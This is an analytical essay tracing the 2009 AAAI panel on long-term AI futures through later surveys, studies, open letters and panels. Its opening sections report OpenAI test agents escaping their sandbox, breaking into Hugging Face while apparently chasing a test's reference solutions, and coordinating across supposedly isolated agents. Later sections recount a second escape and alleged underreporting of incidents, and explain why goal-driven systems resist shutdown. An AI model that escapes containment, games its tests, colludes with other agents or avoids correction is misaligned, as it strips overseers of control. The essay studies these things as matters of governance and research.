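In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The test environment was supposed to cut the agents off from the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that they got around those controls, and described their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests.

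Hugging Face's investigators thought the agent had guessed where the test's reference solutions might be and gone looking for them instead of doing the task. They recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, and the activity inside the company's systems lasted about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the intruders reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to such tests. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

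OpenAI temporarily lost control of these agents. For several days it neither directed nor stopped them because it did not know what they were doing, but it could stop them once it knew.

Whether it was "large-scale" depends on what the panel meant by the term. It involved more agents, travelling further, than anything people had seen before, but the damage was small and little changed outside two companies. The chairs used the phrase next to "intelligence explosion" and "singularity", after describing novels in which robots escape human control, so they most likely meant something society-wide and hard to reverse. On that reading, the panel has not been wrong about large-scale loss of control.

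The incident still weakens the panel's case for comfort. The agents were pursuing a score on a test. They did not improve themselves, and nothing suggests that they wanted power. The panel was answering futurists and novelists who had made loss of control seem to require a superintelligence with its own ambitions, and it did not describe this more ordinary route. A more capable system with access to something more important than datasets could do far more harm in the same way. In the panel's favour, the failure happened in a test, investigators reconstructed it, and OpenAI changed its security afterwards, which is how engineers usually make dangerous machines safer.

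It is less clear whether the changes were enough. On 20 September an agent again escaped its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint claims that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported 27 incidents. No court has tested these allegations, and a loss of control would not necessarily mean a successful attack.

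The panel anticipated some of this better than its verdict on control suggests. Waltz's group raised the question of liability, which California is now trying to answer with public nuisance and unfair competition laws that legislators did not write with such systems in mind. McAllester's group wanted research on verification, and in his 2015 talk Selman suggested two forms it could take: provable limits on a system's behaviour, and separate AI modules that "watch" a running system. OpenAI's plan after the break-in includes something like the second, as it intends to monitor the reasoning its models write out as they work.

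The panel had separated criminals who use AI from machines that escape control. The intruder at Hugging Face fit both groups, because the break-in looked like a crime to its victim but no criminal had ordered it.

### Twenty years, a thousand years and the current surveys

The panelists' estimates of how long human-level AI might take ranged from 20 years to 1,000, which would mean arrival between 2029 and 3009. Such a wide range was not unusual. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said in 2002 that it might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take as long as 500.

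Expert timelines have shortened since then, but experts still disagree. AI Impacts lists a 2022 survey with 461 respondents and a 2023 survey with 1,714. The respondents had published at leading AI venues, which in the 2023 survey included the AAAI conference. Their combined answers were as follows.

| Survey | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by | 90 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
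| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |

Only about one in six of those invited responded, so the answers may not represent the whole field. The halfway date moved 13 years closer in a single year, after ChatGPT had made progress in language models widely visible. This suggests that experts' forecasts depend heavily on recent events. The panel's forecasts did too, and the events leading up to 2009 had been disappointing.

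In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of a standing panel made up of experts and people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The experts' median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that general AI existed. If it arrived by then, their median year was 2050, and the forecasters' was 2047. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, the July 2026 estimate for the first general AI system was October 2032. The forum post on METR's measurements gave a median of three years.

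Much of this disagreement is over definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a system better than nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a harder test than most. The panel members who gave figures of 20 and 1,000 years may also have meant different things by human-level AI, and the chairs never recorded their definitions. The March 2009 survey did give AGI researchers named milestones.

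The long end of the panel's range of 20 to 1,000 years now looks much weaker than the short end. It extends to 3009, centuries past the date by which the 2023 respondents thought human-level AI 90 per cent likely. The short end could still be right. It is the only part that anyone now living will see tested, and human-level AI would have to arrive before 2029 to prove it wrong.

### Crime, impersonation and simulated feeling

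The panel's near-term warnings, such as the one about malicious use, have held up best. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health-care providers and government bodies, and to help decide how much ransom to demand. That November it reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used the same agent to attack about thirty organizations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Some security specialists thought this estimate was exaggerated, and Anthropic was describing its own product, but nobody seriously disputes that criminals and governments now use AI in this way.

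The panel had expected smarter viruses and worms, and attendees told the New York Times that some worms already defied extermination and had reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence. In 2025, criminals mostly used the simpler method of opening an account with an AI company and asking its general-purpose assistant for help. This gave the company a chance to notice them and shut them out. The panel had no reason to consider this defence because such companies did not exist at the time.

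Attendees had also wondered what a criminal could do with a speech program that could pass for human. In February 2025 fraudsters imitating the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, phoned wealthy business people and asked for money to free kidnapped journalists. One business person, Massimo Moratti, sent nearly a million euros, which the police later traced and froze. A few months later an impostor sent voice messages imitating Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted three foreign ministers.

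The warning about machines that simulate emotion has also held up. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant and had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. The following month the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. About sixteen years earlier, the panel had recommended bringing in psychologists and legal scholars to work on this kind of problem.

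These successes deserve only moderate credit as forecasts. Criminals have taken up almost every useful technology, so it was easy to predict that they would use this one. The panel also gave no dates and did not estimate how much harm to expect. Its warnings were valuable because they came with advice to work on defences before anyone had seen an attack. That advice was sound regardless of when the attacks came.

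### Which judgements were unreasonable?

A fair judgement of the panel depends on what an informed person could have believed in February 2009. Many such people were more sceptical than the panel. Fortnow, who reported McAllester's views sympathetically, thought that people had a self-awareness and powers of reasoning beyond any machine and that "we'll never see a Singularity". Doubting an intelligence explosion was an ordinary opinion at the time, and the panel was fairly open-minded in declining to rule one out.

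Other informed people gave the possibility more weight. According to h+ Magazine (2010), even the most pessimistic respondents at the AGI conference that March saw at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching some milestone of general AI within a few decades. They were a small group who had chosen to work on the subject, but a careful sceptic who knew their views and McAllester's would have had trouble putting the chance much below a few per cent.

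A chance of a few per cent is low enough to justify the panel's scepticism but too high to justify its advice to share scientists' "overall comfort", because the same report proposed no way of controlling such machines if they arrived. People living downstream of a dam would not feel comfortable if told it had a 95 per cent chance of holding for thirty years.

The panel's members already knew that robots perceived the world poorly, and they could have based a better public message on that. They could have said that they were not worried yet, that they would reconsider if machines learned to perceive the world, and that someone should check every few years. Selman later gave better machine perception as the main reason his colleagues had changed their minds.

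## What did the panel leave behind?

Horvitz later set up a study that checks on AI every few years, though the panel had never asked anyone to do this. The study is the most substantial result that anyone has traced to the panel. The panel also helped inspire a research agenda in 2015. The panel does not seem to have produced any rule that a company has had to follow.

### Was there any norm or rule?

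The biologists who met in February 1975 had federal guidelines by June 1976. Nothing comparable followed the 2009 meeting. Grosz and Stone, who were panel members and had good reason to mention a larger effect, say the panel's findings and the reactions to them led Horvitz to design his long-term study. They name no guideline, law or company policy that came from the panel.

One reason is that the panel gave officials nothing to adopt. The NIH could turn the 1975 statement into grant conditions because the biologists had matched kinds of experiment to levels of containment. A DARPA official who wanted to act on the interim report could have funded research on verification, but the report contained no conditions to attach to the funding. If the chairs had published the research guidelines that members apparently discussed, an agency could at least have tried them.

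The closest thing to a norm was the Principles of Robotics, published in 2011 by a British public funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Their only link to the panel is Boden, who helped write them. The principles hold people, not robots, responsible for what robots do, and they oppose robots that exploit vulnerable users by hiding that they are machines. Waltz's group had worried about much the same deception. But the council offered the principles as a basis for debate, and nobody seems to have claimed that the panel prompted them. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) lists the principles and the panel as separate efforts on professional ethics, along with a new AAAI committee on the impact of AI.

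The Partnership on AI would be a more important legacy if it had come from the panel, but the two are linked only through Horvitz. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced this non-profit body in September 2016 to work out good practices with academics and campaigners. Horvitz helped to found it and is now its chair emeritus. In a talk three months after the launch, he traced his Stanford study back to the panel but did not connect the panel with the Partnership. He may well have taken ideas from one to the other, but firms were by then under public pressure to show that they were acting responsibly, which is enough to explain why they joined. The Partnership's recommendations are also voluntary.

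### A study meant to last a hundred years

Horvitz wrote in his 2014 memo that many of the panel's questions were too difficult to deal with in a single setting. He proposed a century-long study to Stanford University early that year because he thought a university would be the most stable host. Stanford accepted in June, and the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, began in December with its own endowment. A standing committee with rotating membership recruits a new panel every five years to report on AI and its effects.

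In 2016, four of the seven members of AI100's standing committee had been on the 2009 panel (Grosz, Horvitz, Mackworth and Mitchell). So had five of the seventeen members of the panel that wrote AI100's first report (Etzioni, Kraus, Parkes, Tambe and Stone, who chaired it). The AI100 panel was broader, though, with specialists in law, economics and city planning, and researchers from Microsoft and Google.

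Loss of control is one of eighteen topics in Horvitz's memo. He asked whether the feared outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what research would help. This was more open than the interim report's treatment, because he asked how likely the outcomes were instead of telling readers that the likelihood was low. But he wrote that anxieties need to be addressed "even if they are unwarranted", and suggested that studies could reduce them by showing that the outcomes were infeasible or by offering guidance that made the outcomes less likely. He did not mention that a study might find the anxieties justified without finding a remedy.

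The new project kept the panel's double task of investigating anxieties and calming them. Under another topic, Horvitz asked whether anxiety about loss of control might slow or stop important research. He also expected missed opportunities to keep outweighing the concerns some people had raised, because he believed people were dying as a result of hospitals' slowness to adopt useful AI.

### The 2016 report

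The standing committee expected to have several years to prepare its first report. Grosz and Stone recall that within a few months it saw that AI was entering daily life too fast for that, and it shortened the schedule. It asked for a study of life in a typical North American city in 2030. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), covered eight areas, including transport, health care and employment.

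This choice of subject left little room for discussing loss of control. The study panel reported "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It added that nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to in the near future. Its overview, which is still on AI100's website, went further and said that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". The 2009 panel had only called the radical outcomes unlikely. Two years after the study panel's report, Grosz and Stone still described general-purpose AI as science fiction.

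Neither Stone's panel nor the earlier one had examined the case for concern in public. Grosz and Stone explain that Stone's panel gave little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, because it wanted to give readers a sober account by people at the heart of the field. That is sensible if the experts have correctly judged which positions are excessive, but in 2016 they had not. The panel thought each application of AI needed "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". This was a fair description at the time, but within about seven years people were using a single chatbot to write programs, translate letters and explain their blood tests.

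The study panel also predicted that autonomous transport would soon be commonplace. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in some cities, but most people have never ridden in one. The experts had expected specialized systems like these to arrive soon and had hardly expected general-purpose ones, yet general-purpose systems reached far more people first.

The report helped shape a series of workshops held by the White House's science office, and Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak when he announced a national AI strategy. AI100 also gave rise to the AI Index, an annual collection of data on AI research, investment and public opinion, whose ninth edition is Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). Governments can use this data, and the Index tracks progress far more often than AI100's main reports do. These efforts inform people, but none of them binds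 a company. The study panel also opposed regulating AI as a whole, which it thought would be misguided because "AI isn't one thing".

### From science fiction to emerging risk

The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022), appeared in September 2021 and answered fourteen questions, including what the main dangers of AI were. Boutilier was the only member of the 2009 panel among its seventeen authors. Stanford HAI, the university institute that runs AI100, summarized the report's message as AI having reached a turning point. AI now affected people every day, which made it more urgent to deal with problems such as discrimination by algorithms and deliberate deception. The most pressing dangers the report identified were of this kind and did not include loss of control, but it did return to the prospects for more general AI, which the first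 report had set aside.

The 2021 panel also annotated the 2016 report, and visitors to AI100's website can turn the annotations on. Few expert bodies make it so easy to compare their predictions with what happened, and the 2009 panel did not.

AI100's five-year reporting cycle was too slow to keep up with AI. ChatGPT appeared fourteen months after the 2021 report, and the next report was not due until 2026. In the meantime, some of AI100's leaders published their own recommendations. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) sets out ten priorities. Three of its four authors, Horvitz, McIlraith and Stone, had been on the 2009 panel. The last priority concerns catastrophic outcomes, including "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". The paper calls for researchers to simulate such threats in advance and for governments to pass laws that would keep powerful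 systems off the market unless they met standards of due diligence.

This is the clearest change of position by members of the panel. In 2009 their group had thought scientists should explain why they were comfortable, but now three of them were asking for laws. Stone had also chaired the 2016 report, which expressed doubts about regulation. The article does not explain what changed their minds, but it mentions new abilities emerging from neural networks, so improvements in the technology were probably a major reason.

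They also asked for more university resources so that scholars could work on problems when they first arose "rather than when it is too late". Berg's 2008 warning used nearly the same words, but Horvitz and colleagues wanted to rebuild academic strength when companies already dominated the field.

AI100 published its third report on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University chaired the study panel, and McIlraith now leads the standing committee that commissioned the report. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists its twelve main findings, including that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be today. The study panel also found that governance was fragmented, with little agreement between countries, and that the public had had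 little say. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the study panel drew attention to a survey in which 56 per cent of experts but only 17 per cent of the American public expected AI to be good for the country over the next twenty years.

AI100 has thus corrected itself in public, a real achievement that was possible because Horvitz had arranged for somebody to ask the same questions again. It did less well as an early warning, since its main reports did not acknowledge that such risks had emerged until four months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

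### The 2015 research agenda

The panel's other documented influence was on a list of research priorities to which attendees of the January 2015 San Juan conference contributed. Russell and colleagues published the list in *AI Magazine*, the AAAI's journal. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the list. Russell and colleagues name the panel among the efforts that shared their motivation, describe their work as a natural continuation, and thank Dietterich, Horvitz, Parkes and Selman for their comments.

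The paper quotes the panel selectively. It includes the "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, but an ellipsis replaces the rest of the sentence, in which the chairs extended that scepticism to a singularity and to large-scale loss of control. The quotation then continues with the requests for research on verification and on what an intelligence explosion would be. The advice to reassure the public is also missing. This was a reasonable way to use an old document in a paper meant to win support for research, but someone who knew the panel only from this paper would think the panel was more worried than it was.

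The agenda is much more precise than the panel's request. Russell and colleagues divide the problem of building a reliable system into four parts.

- Verification, the only part the panel had clearly asked for, means proving that a system meets its specification.
- Validity means making sure that a system that meets its specification doesn't still do something unwanted.
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating it.
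- Control means being able to correct a system after it has started to operate.

A verification proof shows that a system will meet certain requirements if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. A correct proof can still fail to protect anyone if the assumptions are false or the requirements were badly chosen. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible will repeatedly dump and collect the same dirt if it can empty its own container. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a similar fault.

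Russell and colleagues draw on Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom to argue that more capable systems are harder to control. A system that chooses whatever actions best complete its task will tend to avoid anything that would stop it, including a person who wants to switch it off. It would do this even without a wish to survive, because being switched off makes the task less likely to succeed. Russell and colleagues call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and they want researchers to find out how to design one. Their argument explains specifically how people could lose control, which the interim report did not.

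They also saw a special difficulty with machines that improve themselves, which would have to check that their modified versions were still safe. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a formal system powerful enough for the job cannot straightforwardly prove that a system much like itself is reliable. It was not clear in 2015 whether this problem could be solved.

Russell and colleagues also filled a gap in the panel's reasoning about probability. They accepted that researchers disagreed widely on whether machines would ever surpass people at most mental tasks. But they argued that any more than negligible chance justified a modest amount of research, just as a small chance of fire justifies insuring a house. The argument does not show how much research is needed or whether research alone would be enough.

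The agenda helped to establish a field, and the first round of grants from Musk's $10 million followed within months, but it did not set a norm for developers. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind commented on the draft, so at least one future frontier developer knew its contents, but neither he nor anyone else promised to hold back a system until researchers had solved the problems it listed.

### Where the members went

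At least five of the 22 panel members who worked at universities or academic institutes in early 2009 later took company posts. Ng worked at Google from 2011 and was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu from 2014 to 2017. Boutilier moved to Google in 2015, and Veloso went to the bank JPMorgan in 2018 to lead its AI research. Tambe, by then at Harvard, took on a second role at Google around 2019. Stone stayed at Texas and also became executive director of Sony AI America.

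Thrun, who already worked for both Google and Stanford, gave up his tenured post and started the online-teaching company Udacity. Horvitz became Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, from 2014 to 2022. Waltz died in 2012 and Boden in 2025.

Counting Horvitz, Dean and Thrun, at least eight of the 25 panel members, about a third, have held company posts. The panel made no rules, so none of them left to escape one. Still, Ng moved to Google only about two years after the meeting, which shows how briefly a group can count as independent.

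### What members have said since

Six members have spoken about loss of control often enough, or clearly enough, to compare.

McAllester has been the most consistent. In 2014 he wrote on his blog that nobody could really predict when human-level AI would arrive, so it was prudent to think about how to make it friendly. He proposed giving each machine the mission of serving a particular person within the law. Hibbard's point about obedient machines and their owners applies to this proposal too.

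Selman had become more concerned by 2015, as his San Juan talk shows. Dietterich's view was more mixed. He and Horvitz wrote "Rise of Concerns about AI" for *Communications of the ACM* in October 2015, when Dietterich was president of the AAAI. They doubted that machines could undergo a runaway intelligence explosion, because the theory of computation limits how efficiently any program can learn and reason, but they accepted that self-improvement might still bring significant jumps in ability. They also pointed out that an autonomous system with access to something dangerous, such as weapons or a large share of a financial market, could do great harm without being especially intelligent. This describes the Hugging Face break-in better than anything in the interim report does.

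In 2015, while at Baidu, Ng dismissed worries about evil machines by comparing them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is persuasive only if the danger is very far away and preparing for it can wait. Etzioni asked the AAAI's fellows, senior researchers honoured by the society, when they expected superintelligence, and reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* in 2016. Of the 80 who replied, more than nine in ten said it was over 25 years away or would never come. He concluded that experts did not see a threat. But a danger more than 25 years away can still deserve attention, as Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine.

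In 2020 Etzioni suggested watching for "canaries", achievements that would signal that human-level AI was getting closer, such as machines that could formulate their own learning problems. The 2009 panel could have recommended watching for warning signs of this kind.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did at least one member of the 2009 panel, Horvitz. Ng publicly disagreed, saying that AI would be part of the answer to threats such as pandemics and climate change. A missing signature is weak evidence of what any other panelist thought, because that person may never have seen the statement, may have disliked its wording, or may not sign such things.

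In June 2025, Horvitz criticized a proposal in Congress to ban American states from regulating AI for ten years, and argued that good regulation could speed up the field. The *Financial Times* had reported that his employer, Microsoft, was among the companies lobbying for the ban.

Of the six, McAllester, Selman and Dietterich worked at universities or academic institutes, and all three thought the subject deserved serious study. Among the three who worked elsewhere, Horvitz agreed with them, while Ng and Etzioni were dismissive. This seems to offer some support for Berg, but if the two dismissive members were picked from the six at random, there would be a one-in-five chance that both came from the second group. The result also depends on how we classify Etzioni, whose institute was a non-profit with no rival to beat. If we count him as an academic, each group has one dismissive member.

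A larger sample would not separate cause from effect. Ng might have been dismissive because he worked for a company, or he might have joined one because he was already optimistic. To tell which, we would need to know what each member thought in February 2009, before the job changes, but the chairs recorded only the overall opinion.

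## Did deliberation after commercialization go differently?

By the time anyone repeated the 2009 panel's exercise, companies employed many of the leading AI researchers, and they soon owned the most capable systems. The table compares the panel with a conference at Asilomar in 2017, a second AAAI panel in 2025, an open letter from company employees in July 2026 and a scientific paper from September 2026. The people behind the later efforts took loss of control more seriously than the 2009 panel did, but nobody has traced a binding rule for companies to any of those efforts.

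| Deliberation | Who convened it | Participants from industry | View of the danger, and request | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 panel | The AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft | 3 of 25 | Loss of control is unlikely; reassure the public and study verification | Horvitz founded AI100 |
| 2017 conference | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | Mixed, including heads of AI laboratories | Plan for catastrophic risks; put strict controls on self-improving systems | Thousands signed the principles, and California's legislature endorsed them |
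| AAAI panel, 2025 | The AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM | 4 of 25 | The means to handle AI's risks are lacking; look for warning signs and work across disciplines | The AAAI held video discussions |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | All | Companies may be close to automating AI research; the US should support tools for slowing it | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter |
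| Paper on the intelligence explosion, September 2026 | Its authors | Mixed, including OpenAI and Anthropic staff | AI might automate months-long research projects by mid-2028 | Too recent to tell |

### The 2017 conference and its principles

The Future of Life Institute invited researchers, entrepreneurs, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar for two and a half days in January 2017, as a sequel to its San Juan meeting. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) puts attendance at more than 1,000, which is hard to believe of a short, invitation-only meeting. The figure may include people who signed the principles afterwards. Selman discussed superintelligence on stage with Musk, Kurzweil, Bostrom and Hassabis. Eight years earlier, he had helped summarize a debate about Kurzweil's ideas that Kurzweil did not attend.

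The institute kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. Several differ sharply from the 2009 panel's message. Participants agreed that, without a consensus among experts, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. They wanted planning for catastrophic risks to be in proportion to the expected impact, so even a small chance of enormous harm could deserve a lot of work. The 2009 panel's advice to reassure the public did not include such planning. The participants also wanted strict safety and control measures for systems that improve or copy themselves, and cooperation between teams so that nobody would cut corners on safety.

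But the 2017 principles did not define "strict," specify who would check compliance, or set consequences for companies that ignored them. A biologist in 1976 could look up an experiment in the NIH guidelines to see what kind of laboratory it needed, but a company that uses AI for much of its own research cannot tell from the principles whether it has gone too far.

The vagueness may explain the breadth of support. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a question-and-answer page, notes that leaders of AI laboratories agreed to the principles, and so did researchers who doubt that AI threatens human survival, such as Yann LeCun, then at Facebook. They may have found common ground, or the principles may not have required anyone to make concessions.

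The principles did have some effect. Blue and Hogan describe them as among the first public AI principles and say they influenced later ones. California's legislature endorsed them in a 2018 resolution, which imposed no duties on companies.

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter that cited the principles and asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people have signed it, but apart from Musk almost no leaders of AI companies did, and no leading developer announced a pause in response. The biologists of the 1970s stopped their research before agreeing on rules, whereas in AI the agreement came first. By the time the institute asked for a pause, companies were already selling products and competing with one another, the situation Berg had warned about in 2008.

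### Did the 2017 conference strengthen industry's hold?

Blue and Hogan think deliberation went differently after commercialization. In their account, publicly funded scientists led the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, while a connected group of wealthy people and technology institutions with a financial interest in AI ran the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI. The founders of the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2017 conference, include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Viktoriya Krakovna of DeepMind. Blue and Hogan quote Paul Berg's warning about corporate scientists and conclude that his model doesn't work once industry has interests at stake.

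Their second complaint is about the agenda. The biologists of 1975 discussed laboratory hazards they understood. The 2017 participants spent much of their time on superintelligence, although AI systems were already discriminating against people and helping companies watch them. Blue and Hogan argue that this focus drew attention away from the companies responsible. They also name scholars who had studied such harms but were absent, including Emily Bender, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru.

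In 2000 the lawyer and ethicist Alexander Capron brought many of the organizers of the 1975 conference back to Asilomar, along with philosophers, historians and government officials. According to Blue and Hogan, the group agreed that the 1975 format was no longer appropriate, because opinion about biotechnology had become polarized and commercial interests in genomics had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. They wanted a wider range of people to take part. The 2017 conference included lawyers, economists and philosophers, but the public had no say in the agenda.

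Still, the evidence that the conference increased industry's power is thin. Blue and Hogan say that its sessions were partly about circumventing regulation, but the session on law that they quote was about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI. They name no law that the principles prevented. If the institute's purpose was to serve the companies, its later demand for a pause is hard to explain, since nearly all of the companies' leaders declined to sign it. The conference may simply have failed to restrain an industry that would have grown just as powerful without it.

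The argument that company researchers had to attend the conference because only they had the evidence was weak in 2017. Leading laboratories still published much of their research, and outsiders had found much of the evidence on discrimination and surveillance.

The case for including developers has since become stronger. Stanford HAI reports that many foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) from industry are more than 50 times larger than those from universities. The same institute's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) describes corporate laboratories as "turning inward". A discussion of loss of control in 2026 that left out the developers would miss facts that only they have.

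That is a reason to make companies share what they know, and perhaps to include their researchers in the deliberations. It doesn't follow that companies should choose the subjects or write the rules. METR's staff have studied confidential material at Anthropic without being employees there, so outsiders can sometimes get the evidence too.

### The AAAI asks again

The AAAI ran a second presidential panel, on the future of AI research, between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Rossi, the society's president, and 24 researchers she had invited held monthly calls and met for one full day in January 2025. They covered 17 topics, from hardware to geopolitics. Rossi, by then the outgoing president, announced the results at the society's 2025 conference (Smith, 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*).

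This panel is the closest equivalent to the 2009 one. It also had 25 members, seven of whom had served on the earlier panel (Dietterich, Etzioni, Horvitz, Mackworth, Selman, Stone and Tambe). The AAAI (2025) member list shows three people who held only company posts, at IBM, Microsoft and Sony, and one, Stone, who worked for both Sony and the University of Texas. In 2009, two members held only company posts and one held both kinds. Nobody on the new panel came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, although Google's Peter Norvig was an additional contributor to the chapter on general AI.

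Unlike Horvitz and Selman, Rossi also surveyed the wider field, receiving 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students. Most respondents (67 per cent) were mainly affiliated with academia, and 19 per cent worked in corporate research. Just over half of all respondents were in North America, and about a fifth each were in Asia and Europe.

The result that made the news, reported in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, was that 76 per cent of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough to produce general AI. The question covered all current approaches, not just language models. Teun van der Weij adds in a short forum post on the survey that 77 per cent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing general AI directly, which 23 per cent preferred.

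People have read too much into the 76 per cent figure. Someone can doubt that scaling will be enough for general AI and still expect a new method to succeed within a few years. Companies have also changed their methods since the survey, so later progress is not a clean test of the answer. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body, so the figure on general AI may come from fewer than 475 people.

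Panel members disagreed about whether people overestimated or underestimated AI. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT who chaired the chapter on public perceptions, told Gizmodo that people were too ready to accept the hype as accurate. In the survey, 79 per cent said that public perceptions of AI's abilities did not match reality. Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia, another chapter chair, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimated the best systems because perceptions lagged a year or two behind the technology.

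The chapter on ethics and safety, chaired by Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, differs most from the interim report of 2009. Conitzer and Russell explain how people might lose control of AI, with much the same argument about badly chosen objectives and self-preservation as in the 2015 research agenda, which Russell co-wrote. They call current methods of aligning AI with human wishes "extremely brittle". One of their research questions, which the 2009 panel had not asked, is what the early warning signs of AI escaping human control might be.

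Conitzer and Russell also explain why the field had been slow to discuss such things. They write that after several AI winters brought on by over-promising, researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future and left it to philosophers such as Bostrom. This supports the idea that past embarrassments helped keep the 2009 panel calm, but neither of them sat on that panel, so they were describing the profession in general.

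The AAAI's members were less concerned with control than the chapter's chairs were. Respondents named misinformation (75 per cent), privacy (59 per cent) and responsibility (49 per cent) as the most pressing ethical challenges. Asked how to make AI safe, 74 per cent favoured education, 72 per cent technical research and 61 per cent regulation. Judging by the percentages, about 160 people answered these questions, and they were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. Their priorities resemble the near-term worries of the 2009 panel, but a majority now wanted regulation.

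In the chapter, Conitzer and Russell are ambivalent about the place of universities. They think academics have a natural role in ethics and safety because they have no duty to shareholders, but leading models are too large and expensive for universities to build. They ask whether academics need far more computing power, whether partnerships with companies would create too great a conflict of interest, and whether the problem will pass if scale comes to matter less. Rossi's introduction adds that more and more researchers work in companies because the hardware is there, which makes it harder for universities to keep students and recruit staff. According to Stanford HAI, new AI PhDs were equally likely to go into academia or industry in 2011, but by 2020 nearly 70 per cent went to the private sector.

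One respondent wrote, "My students graduate and do exactly the opposite of what the world needs". If this is common, students may abandon the norms their professors agreed on when they take their first job. In the 1970s, the companies learned gene splicing from the people who had written the rules. AI companies still hire from universities, but much of the knowledge they need to train the largest models now exists only inside the companies.

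The follow-up has been modest. The AAAI organized a series of video discussions that began with general AI (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025) and had reached scientific integrity by July 2026 (AIhub, *AAAI presidential panel*, 2026). In a submission to the US government, the AAAI (2025) asked for basic research funding to support many different approaches, because researchers had once undervalued neural networks. That is a sensible lesson from the developments that surprised the 2009 panel, but the AAAI addressed it to funders and asked nothing of companies.

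### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatory list that day, with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day there were 1,224, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, which also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. The signers include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026).

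The signers wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that society "may need the option to buy time". The blogger Manton Reece (2026) quoted that sentence and added, "Foothills of the singularity." In 2009 the AAAI's experts had tried to calm people who talked like this, but now the people building the systems were among those raising the alarm.

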